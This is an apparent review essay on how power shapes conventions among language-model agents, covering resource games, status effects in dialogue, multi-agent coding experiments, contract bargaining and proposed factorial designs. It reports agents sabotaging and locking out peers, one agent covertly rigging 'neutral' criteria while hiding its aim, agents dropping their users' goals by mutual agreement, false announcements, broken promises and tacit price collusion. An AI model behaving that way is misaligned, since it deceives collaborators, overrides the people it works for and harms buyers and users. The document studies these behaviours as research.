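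Borah found that the larger the share a boss or king took, the sooner the stock ran out (a correlation of −0.86 across the 11 models), and concluded that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the stock. But the rules of the game closely link the two measures, since a large take shortens the game almost automatically. The correlation also does not reflect how peasants contribute to the depletion when they take too much out of fear.

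Gemini's king seems to have been at a disadvantage. Each of its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king took less than its share in all but one. The king's restraint preserved the stock for 12 rounds. Moving last has both an advantage and a drawback in this game, because the king can see what the peasants have taken but can then preserve the stock only by taking less itself. Its right to take everything is of little use before the last round if it is trying to preserve the stock for future rounds.

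In the six models of the main comparison, kings announced a false figure for the stock in 108 of 115 rounds. Most models' kings understated it, which gives peasants a reason to take less. Compared with games under an ordinary king, kings took a larger share and payoffs were less equal. Games were also 0.7 rounds shorter, but that difference could easily be chance.

The titles "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced them with neutral letters for two models, GPT-4o still preserved the stock in all five runs, and GPT-4o mini still used it up almost immediately.

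In the experiment with people, the kings in 19 groups took an average of 18.16 units, according to Borah. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took a similar 17.4, while Llama's took 60 and GPT-4o mini's took 72.6. But Cox and colleagues had each group play only once, so the human kings had no future stock to protect. The model kings did, which makes GPT-4o's low take less remarkable and the other two models' high takes harder to explain as self-interest.

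SovSim measures restraint in using a resource, not the forming of a convention. Within a round, an agent gains a third of a point and loses a quarter for every extra unit it takes, whatever the others do, so agents do not need to coordinate their choices as they would in a coordination game. Over 12 rounds, however, several ways of dividing the stock can last. The agents could take 15 each, or the workers could take 9 and the boss 30. GPT-5's unequal division looks rather like a convention, but Borah did not test whether its agents would have kept to another division if they had started with it. The agents also could not talk, punish each other or form a coalition against the boss, the usual ways people change such an arrangement.

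### Higher and lower status in conversation

SovSim's kings had real power over the stock, and their title made no difference. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave agents titles without such power. They used 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, or bishop and priest. Each agent received a short description of the person it was to play, and the two then talked for up to 15 turns. Human raters saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

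Vijjini and colleagues looked for effects that psychologists have found in people. Leaders, for example, tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people they lead. People also tend to give an argument more weight when it comes from someone of higher status. Each cell in the table gives the lower-status speaker's figure first. The pronoun figures are percentages of all words spoken.

| Model | "I", "me", "my" | "We", "us", "our" | Successful attempts to persuade |
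| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08, 2.02 | 3.91, 4.07 | 20.5%, 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.79 | 25.0%, 30.9% |
| Phi | 0.35, 0.36 | 1.30, 1.34 | 18.3%, 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48, 2.39 | 4.13, 4.30 | 16.9%, 18.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32, 1.66 | 2.94, 3.66 | 19.5%, 23.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15, 0.77 | 3.15, 3.71 | 15.7%, 18.2% |

In four of the six models, the higher-status speaker said "we" more and "I" less, as in humans. The pattern was strongest in GPT-4.1, where the higher-status speaker said "we" about seven times more per thousand words and "I" about seven times less. The differences were much smaller in the two Llama models, and Qwen and Phi showed none. This difference in style does not mean that the higher-status agent got its way more often.

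The persuasion results relate more directly to power. With every model, agents persuaded others more often when they had the higher status, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points. The gap is modest, since most attempts failed regardless of the agent's status. GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had worked, and human annotators agreed with about 80% of its verdicts. Random judging errors would make a real gap look smaller, but a bias toward counting higher-status agents' attempts as successful would make it look larger.

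Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less susceptible to status. This is uncertain, because they report a persuasion gap for the larger Llama model of 1.6 points in one comparison and more than 5 in another. They also report that the effects of status fade during a conversation, but the persuasion gap shrank only slightly. In Qwen, for example, it fell from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen.

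Telling GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority almost closed the gap between the two kinds of speaker, but it also reduced successful attempts to under 2% for both. The model had apparently stopped accepting anyone's arguments instead of judging them on their merits. Agents were also somewhat more likely to go along with harmful requests from a higher-status partner.

The most relevant test for the study of conventions was whether speakers adapt to each other's style. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of the words when principals talk to each other and 4% when teachers do. A principal talking to a teacher has adapted if the principal's rate is closer to 4% than to 1%. Vijjini and colleagues applied this test to eight types of word. In people, the lower-status speaker usually adapts more. Agents running on the Llama, Qwen and Phi models adapted on six or seven of the eight types, but there was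 no statistically significant difference between higher- and lower-status speakers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 adapted on about four, roughly the number expected by chance. Higher status therefore made agents a little more persuasive, but it did not make their partners adapt more to their way of speaking.

### Appointed chiefs and incompatible goals

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger test of titles. Teams of up to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based fantasy game. Some teams received only a general instruction to work together, some received a list of roles such as core programming or play testing, and some received a prompt that named one agent as CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it. These differences had little effect, and all the games were bad.

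The choice of model had a much larger effect on how the agents worked together. Large teams running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, but these often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts because each mostly kept to its own files. This resembles the rule that owners stay and intruders back down, although Anthropic did not test whether the agents expected each other to follow it. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on shared files.

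The experiment is weak evidence about authority. Anthropic averaged its measures of coordination over the three kinds of instructions, so readers cannot tell from them whether agents obeyed the CEO. And even a CEO whom everyone obeyed would have helped little if none of the agents could design a good game.

In another experiment, the agents had equal power but incompatible goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first none of them knew about the others. Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work. Anthropic ran this for four hours at a time, 120 times per model, and sorted the outcomes into four types:

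- **Force**: one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity**: all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce**: all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Not settled**: the conflict was still going on at the end.

Runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and then gave up its advantage, so the 98% figure overstates how peaceful the model was. Anthropic also found that more capable models could take forceful action faster, so greater ability did not by itself make agents more cooperative.

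None of the three agents started with more rights than the others, so an agent that won by force gained its power during the conflict. Their instructions gave them no reason to compromise. Unlike the friend who gives way in the Battle of the Sexes, an agent told to produce a Rust version has failed if the program ends up in Go. Agents that made peace must have acted on something else, perhaps a concern, learned in training, for colleagues or for their users' wider interests. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, cleaned up after themselves and asked a human to decide.

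In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the choice of language themselves by agreeing to build the program in each language and compare how well the versions performed. In one of these runs, the Rust version performed best, and the agents working on Go and TypeScript gave up their claims. The comparison served the same purpose as the coin toss in the Battle of the Sexes.

The contest was not entirely fair, however, because the Rust agent had earlier looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. Its reasoning included a reminder not to make this obvious. An agent that can choose the test has power over the result, even if everyone accepts the test freely. The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for because of an agreement their users had not made.

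Knowing something that others don't can also be a source of power, but it gave most of Anthropic's agents little influence. In groups of four, each agent knew facts that the others lacked. These facts pointed to the right choice, but the facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents either kept their information to themselves or did not insist on it once the group seemed to agree.

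Agents reached some agreements without using power. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, three to eight agents with identical costs sold the same product. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate, they matched each other's prices exactly by watching a public list. Such a shared price is closer to a convention than anything in the dispute over the program, since each seller's best price depends on what it expects the others to charge. It benefits all the sellers, but the buyers pay more and have no say in it.

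### Contracts between unequal partners

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a better outside option. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a 16-square board from one corner to the opposite one. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips, Blue with 14 blue ones, and both have two green chips for the corners. A player gets 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip left, or nothing if it doesn't reach the goal.

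On 40 of the 80 boards, Red can reach the goal alone and Blue cannot. If Red's path takes six steps, for example, Red finishes with ten chips and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If Red uses a chip to cover the one red square that Blue needs, Red ends with 65 and Blue with 75. Both are then better off than before if Blue transfers more than 5 but fewer than 75 points to Red. Nash's solution would divide the combined gain of 70 points equally, giving Red 105 and Blue 35.

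The researchers told the agents to be selfish. In the main version of the game, agents could promise to pay for each other's future steps, but they could also break those promises. Without contracts, none of the six models got both players above the scores they would get on their own on any of the unequal boards. The delay between promise and payment seems to be a large part of the problem. In another version, where players exchanged chips immediately, both players beat those scores on 20% of the unequal boards.

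Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a binding contract before the first move. In a tile contract, players agree which squares they will pay for, and a program enforces the terms. On unequal boards, this raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same, possibly because the agents tended to make even exchanges. In 49% of cases, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. If Red and Blue in the example each pay for one square for the other, both end with 70 points. Blue gains 70 points from this deal and Red gains nothing, although only Red could have refused it without losing points.

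The agents used their advantage more when they bargained over points. In a points contract, a player can promise the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive anything, and with the two Qwen models this happened 74% of the time. The same difference in outside options therefore led to fairly equal terms in tile contracts but very unequal terms in points contracts. Wyse and colleagues suggest that a favourable tile contract is much harder to work out than a demand for 20 points, because an agent has to plan the terms and a new path together.

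Red's advantage had sources besides its outside option. Red always opened the negotiations, and in points contracts it secured about 60% of the points even on boards where the players' positions were equal. Information also mattered, because it is hard for an agent to set terms for its help without knowing how much its partner needs it. In a test with GPT-4.1 on the unequal boards, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and paths, but only 5.1 when they could not.

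Some agents gained an advantage by breaking promises, and contracts reduced that advantage. When GPT-4.1 played against Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other's help, Qwen kept 6% of its promises when it moved first, while GPT-4.1 kept 79%. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With tile contracts, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5, so even Qwen, which had been exploiting its partner, did better.

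A contract without precise terms could do harm. Wyse and colleagues also tested contracts in ordinary language, with another model deciding at each step what the players had agreed. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 46% of the time with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a tile contract. The players often cited the contract as a reason not to trade further, even when it did not cover every square they needed.

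An agent's advantage can also depend on which model it is paired with. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents that did not know each other's private information reached a deal in 98.9% of cases, but the division of the gains varied markedly with which companies' models were bargaining. The same model could do well against one partner and badly against another. Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once per board and mostly paired each model with a copy of itself, so their results on unequal boards may not hold for mixed pairs.

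### Power over an outcome and power over a convention

All these results concern who gets what in a particular game, dispute or conversation. To show that power decides which convention a population adopts, a study would need at least two patterns that could each last and would have to follow the agents into later encounters. In the contract game, each pair bargains only once. The agents that held a contest over programming languages settled one dispute, and nobody checked whether they would use a contest again. An even exchange of squares may reflect a fairness convention that the models learned from people, but the agents did not form it in the experiment.

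Studies that follow conventions over time usually give all agents the same power. In the networks that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested, at least half of the runs were down to three or fewer letters after about 200 rounds, but only a minority had reached a single letter. Bin Tareaf measured influence over an established convention directly, by adding committed minorities. Two models' populations of 24 gave up the old name when 20% of the agents were committed to another, five needed 30% or more, and for two others no share tested was enough. Like other committed minorities, these agents had no preference for the name they imposed, so the figures measure influence rather than power.

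In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to combining the two. They simulated 18 agents over 30 rounds, with two families of six and six agents without relatives. In each round, the agents discussed who should produce what, then each decided for itself. No agent had formal authority, but a stable division of labour emerged. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Agents that made more proposals had more authority by this measure, while talking more or being better off had no clear effect.

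Part of that result is arithmetic, since an agent that makes more proposals gives others more to adopt. The result also reverses the question about power, because the agents started without authority and some gained influence over a shared arrangement as it formed. In SovSim and the contract game, some agents did start with an advantage, but the researchers measured how long a stock lasted and how many points each player earned.

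## How experiments and measurements would change

Researchers who study conventions among AI agents usually report how often the agents agree and how long agreement takes. These two figures cover most of what matters in the original naming game, because every match rewards both agents equally. When agents prefer different options, two populations can have the same figures even though their members fare very differently.

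### Measuring who benefits

Two populations playing the restaurant game could both agree 100% of the time and earn 17 points per meeting, yet divide those points differently. In the first, everyone always goes to the restaurant that the same side prefers, so that side gets 10 points per meeting and the other gets 7. In the second, the sides take turns getting their favourite, and everyone averages 8.5.

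The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, tells them apart. For *n* agents with average payoffs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

*G* is 0 if everyone gets the same and close to 1 if one agent in a large population gets everything. With one agent from each side of the first population, the differences add up to 3 + 3 = 6 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 17 = 68, so *G* is 0.088. In the second population every difference is 0, and so is *G*. The results are the same for whole populations with two sides of equal size. Researchers have to average each agent's payoff over many meetings before calculating *G*. If they calculate *G* for each meeting and then take the average, both populations score 0.088, because one agent gets 10 and the other 7 in every meeting.

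A value of 0.088 is almost the highest that this game allows when everyone agrees, though it looks small. Borah reports equality in SovSim as 1 − *G*. By that measure, GPT-5's groups with a boss scored 0.94, although the boss earned about a third more than each worker. GPT-5's groups with a king scored slightly higher, at 0.95, but all their games ended early and they earned 185 points in total instead of 942. Equality is therefore hard to interpret without the total. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all agents collide every time, yet the result could count as perfectly fair under a measure of equal shares. They recommend reporting total gains, fairness and turn-taking side by side rather than merging them into one index.

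The Gini coefficient *G* also changes when the same number of points is added to every payoff. Adding 100 points, including to the payoff for a mismatch, lowers *G* in the first population from 0.088 to 0.007 without changing the agents' incentives. If agents can lose points, as in the naming game, totals can be close to zero or negative, and *G* is no longer meaningful. It is safer to also report the gap between the two sides in points. Unlike *G*, the gap shows whether the agents that do badly all belong to the same side.

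Some inequality arises by luck. If a coin decides who gets 10 and who gets 7 at each meeting, a large population will have a *G* of about 0.03 after ten meetings and 0.01 after a hundred. A short experiment can therefore appear to show a mild hierarchy when there is none, so researchers should compare their results with random play of the same length.

### Concessions, roles and departures

Points show which side did better but not how. After each mismatch, a researcher can record which agents switch to the other side's favourite in their next encounter. If one side switches 70% of the time and the other 30%, the first is conceding more, even if the population has not yet settled on a convention. Both sides may also switch at the same time and mismatch again.

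Unequal roles make it harder to find out what the agents have agreed on. Suppose agents in position X prefer the name Q, agents in position Y prefer M, and everyone says Q. The convention could be "say Q" or "say what X prefers", and the two produce the same behaviour as long as nobody changes position. The researcher can tell them apart by swapping the agents' positions while each agent keeps its preference. The population then keeps saying Q if it had the first convention and switches to M if it had the second.

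Researchers can test whether power still sustains a convention by swapping the two groups' outside options, the points each gets after a mismatch. Suppose X agents get 4 points after a mismatch, Y agents get 0, and the population has settled on Q. The researchers then give Y agents the 4 points and X agents 0. Agents that choose the best reply to what they remember will keep choosing Q, because they remember only Q. If the population stays with Q, that is therefore weak evidence that power no longer matters.

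Adding committed agents that always say M makes the test more sensitive. With the restaurant payoffs, a Y agent with no outside option should switch to M once more than 41% of its partners say M, and an X agent with 4 points should switch at 67%. After the exchange, these thresholds fall to 33% and 59%. If power helps maintain the convention, overturning it should take fewer committed agents after the exchange than before.

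A convention may also depend on one strong agent. To test this, the researcher can replace that agent with an ordinary one and see whether the others keep to the pattern. If agents remember five encounters, the test has to run until each has had more than five without the strong agent, because before then they may still be responding to memories of it. As a control, the researcher should replace an ordinary agent in other runs, since any newcomer with an empty memory may disturb the group. A pattern that continues after enforcement stops can still be a norm. Anagnou and Salge count it as one if the same group maintained it earlier, as with human norms that people have internalised.

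### A design with sixteen conditions

Adding one feature at a time shows what each does alone, but features may also change each other's effects. For example, in the experiment with people on which SovSim is based, Cox and colleagues varied power and, separately, whether the money began as a common fund or as private money that people could contribute. The payoffs were the same in both versions. According to Borah, kings took an average of $18.16 when the money began as a common fund and $0.63 when it began as private money. Testing only one version would have given a misleading picture of what kings do.

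A factorial design combines every version of every feature. A factorial experiment on conventions could use 24 agents that choose between Q and M. Every encounter would have two positions, and each agent would learn its position from its prompt.

| Feature | Simple version | Added version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction size | Two agents meet | Four agents meet, two in each position, and all must choose the same name |
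| Preferences | Either name pays everyone 8.5 | One name pays X 10 and Y 7, the other pays X 7 and Y 10 |
| Roles | Agents swap positions at random | Each agent keeps its position |
| Outside options | 2 points each without agreement | 4 points for one position and 0 for the other |

In every condition, agreement earns 8.5 points on average and failure earns 2. If these amounts varied, agents might behave differently across conditions simply because some offered more to gain.

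Four features with two versions each make 2⁴ = 16 conditions. One has no added feature, four have one, six have two, four have three, and one has all four. At 40 runs per condition, the experiment needs 640 runs. If each agent makes 30 choices, as in the fastest of the original populations, those runs require about 460,000 calls to a language model.

In each condition, X's favourite should be Q in half of the runs and M in the other half, because some models strongly favour one of the two names. When outside options are unequal, X should have the better one in half of the runs and Y in the rest.

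**Power and role.** Conditions with conflicting preferences and fixed roles can separate these two effects. If X's favourite wins in 60% of runs when X and Y have equal outside options, the position itself gives X an advantage, perhaps because the model defers to whoever the prompt mentions first. Suppose that with unequal options, X's favourite wins in 80% of runs when X has the better option and in 40% when Y has it. The average is still 60%, so the effect of position is unchanged. The effect of power is the 20-percentage-point shift in either direction when one agent has the better option.

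**Power and conflict of interest.** Experiments should also make the same change in outside options where agents share preferences. A better outside option may slow agreement, because agents lose less from a mismatch, but neither side gains from one name winning. If the agents with the better option still tend to get their first choice adopted, they have influence without power in the sense used here. To show how much harm the conflict does by itself, experiments can keep outside options equal and compare shared with conflicting preferences, for example by counting failed encounters.

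An experiment could test whether agents distinguish lasting advantages from passing ones by comparing agents that swap positions with agents that keep them. Under a convention that always favours X, agents that swap positions each average 8.5 in the long run, while agents that keep them get 10 as X or 7 as Y. If Y agents resist the convention no harder when positions are fixed, they are probably responding only to the current encounter.

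Raw agreement rates in pairs and groups of four aren't directly comparable, because agents that choose between two names at random all agree half the time in pairs but only one time in eight in fours. Papadopoulos and colleagues score turn-taking by how far a result has moved from random play towards perfection, and the same calculation works for agreement. An agreement rate of 60% scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 in pairs and (0.6 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.54 in fours. An agent in a group of four also sees three other agents' choices per encounter instead of one, so researchers should compare the speed of agreement both by encounters and by choices seen.

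Forty runs give 40 observations, however many agents each run has, because agents in the same run influence each other. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, also treat the run as the unit and use 30 per condition. For 40 runs to be enough, they must also be able to differ from one another, and several of SovSim's runs did not.

A factorial design can compare the share of runs that reach agreement between all 320 runs that have a feature and the 320 that lack it. That is enough to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points four times out of five. The test of power in the example above has far fewer runs. Only two conditions, one with pairs and one with fours, combine conflicting preferences, fixed roles and unequal options. Together they have 40 runs in which X has the better option and 40 in which Y has it, so the test would reliably detect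 only differences of about 30 points or more. It would make sense to add runs to these two conditions. Cox and colleagues did something similar when their first sessions showed an unusually large effect of kings, and ended up with 19 groups in each condition with a king and seven to nine in each of the others.

### Controls for language models

The wording of a game's instructions can affect how people play, and language models can react even more strongly to details that a researcher would consider irrelevant. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with personas that described the same strategy either plainly or in a more descriptive style. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the plain version and 23% with the more descriptive one.

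The size of the effect varied by model. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two ways of presenting the same information.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Story around the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

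Testing the prompt on one agent would have revealed only part of the problem. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed strategies, the style of the persona changed its cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude and Gemini but reduced it in DeepSeek. Researchers therefore have to test prompts on whole populations also.

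A role label such as "boss" carries stereotypes from training, and an agent may act out the stereotype instead of responding to its position in the game. Borah gave SovSim's agents no names, ages or personalities for this reason. Neutral letters avoid the problem, though they made no difference in the one SovSim game that Borah reran with them. Models can be biased toward some letters, so the labels should rotate between positions.

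**Names and payoffs.** In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the options are always called A and B, in that order, and the payoffs are always listed in the same sequence. The paper leaves open whether this affects the results. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* uses similarly neutral labels, but "Option A" always means defection, so a model biased toward the letter A would look selfish. As a useful check, the study multiplies all payoffs by the same number, which should not change the behaviour of agents that respond only to the incentives. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) turns a similar check into a benchmark by testing whether a model plays the same way when the story changes but the payoffs do not.

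Findings sometimes pass these checks. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) varied the labels and the order of the prompt, and also presented the game as a chief executive's financial decision. The new story did not change the main findings.

Showing agents the payoffs can change their choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma or Chicken. Across 14 models, equilibrium choices became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that were best for the group became 10.6 percentage points less common. Experiments that print a payoff table in the prompt may therefore make agents look more self-interested than they would be in ordinary work. Anagnou and Salge suggest also running a matched version that lets the model decide what matters. The difference between the two versions would show what the model brings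 from training.

Testing all of this as separate conditions would require too many runs. Four more features with two versions each would turn 16 conditions into 256 and 640 runs into 10,240. Researchers can instead vary most controls at random within the 40 runs of each condition, so that their effects cancel out on average. They can then repeat only the most important conditions with, say, a different story.

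**Mixed models.** Populations usually consist of copies of one model, which share the same habits and may be too uniform to stand in for people. According to a review cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured how much the behaviour of such agents varies found less variety than in human populations. In a mixed population, if a stubborn model always holds the position with the better outside option, its stubbornness will look like power, so each model should hold each position equally often.

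If agents can punish each other by taking points, the researcher should also run a version without punishment and another that removes it after a convention has formed. These runs show whether the convention needs punishment to form and whether it needs punishment to last. Models also differ in how they use punishment. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Anagnou and Salge describe, Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better for it, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. Anagnou and Salge add that agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change without doing so, so researchers should measure agents' actions rather than their words.

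None of these controls would settle whether a model is recalling research on conventions, but human participants can also bring such knowledge to an experiment. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes, and call this a human form of data leakage.

### Simple games and rich simulations

The game is still very simple in all sixteen conditions. The agents choose between two names and cannot talk, form a union or leave. Several papers from 2025 disagree about whether research with language models should keep to such games or move towards something closer to a society.

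Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, use Schelling's model of residential segregation to explain the appeal of simple models. The model is useful because its few rules are easy to follow and the pattern they produce appears in many settings, including the separation of oil from water, even though it does not accurately represent any real city. As the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued, simple assumptions matter more than realistic detail when the aim is to understand a basic process.

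Rich simulations have so far given up this clarity without gaining much accuracy. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the result was believable, sometimes made by another language model. Most reported only one run, and none adequately tested how much the results depended on the settings. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a way to measure it, while most described whatever the researchers found notable.

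But a simple game like Schelling's model can also hide real causes. Larooij and Törnberg note that it makes segregation seem the natural result of many individual preferences, and leaves out structural racism and redlining, the refusal of loans and services to certain neighbourhoods. The naming game similarly leaves out power, and giving agents unequal outside options adds only one source of it.

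Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that fixed tasks cannot capture how societies change, and that researchers rarely model coalitions, the breakdown of institutions or the renegotiation of values. They would go much further and let agents and their environment change each other without a fixed end, and they regard unpredictability as desirable. Their point about coalitions matters for the study of power, because agents in the design above have no way to organise.

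La Malfa and colleagues identify other simplifications: prompts usually assign agents their roles, developers train the models to answer users rather than deal with each other, and agents tend to act at the same time or in a fixed order. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers that modelled or discussed agents acting asynchronously, while one list of papers in the field has more than 1,400 entries. Timing matters for conventions because a game with simultaneous choices rules out any advantage from acting first. La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view that researchers need to observe emergence before they can measure it, as biologists did with bird flocks and ant colonies.

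There is currently a stronger case for using simple games to study how power affects a convention. If 16 conditions differ only in known ways, researchers can trace a difference in results to a change in the rules and compare it with exact figures from game theory, such as the thresholds of 33% and 41%. Human experiments can use the same payoffs. When an open-ended simulation ends with one group in charge, the cause could be an early accident, the wording of a persona or many other things. The style of a persona alone changed cooperation substantially, so researchers should measure how much unpredictability comes from the prompt before adding it to their experiments.

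However, the argument is weaker for language models than it was for Schelling's agents, which followed a rule that anyone could read. Larooij and Törnberg stress that a language model remains a black box even in a game with two choices. The experiment can therefore show that a better outside option changed the outcome, but not why the model responded as it did. Larooij and Törnberg also do not oppose richer work in principle. Unlike starlings in a flock, people name the patterns around them, turn them into institutions and then act differently because of them. Agents that use language might make it possible to study this.

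One compromise is to fix part of the behaviour in rules and leave the rest to the models, an approach that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* attributes to Adornetto and colleagues. In the design above, code could still control the payoffs and who meets whom, while the agents could send messages. Adding messages as a fifth feature would bring the design to 32 conditions and 1,280 runs. Letting only agents in the same position message each other would be a first test of whether the weaker side can organise.

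Rich simulations can also suggest what to add to simple games. Anthropic's agents, for example, came up with their own contest between programming languages, which a payoff table with three languages would not have allowed. Researchers can now add such a contest to a simple game as an option, vary which agent chooses the criteria, and count how often that agent wins.
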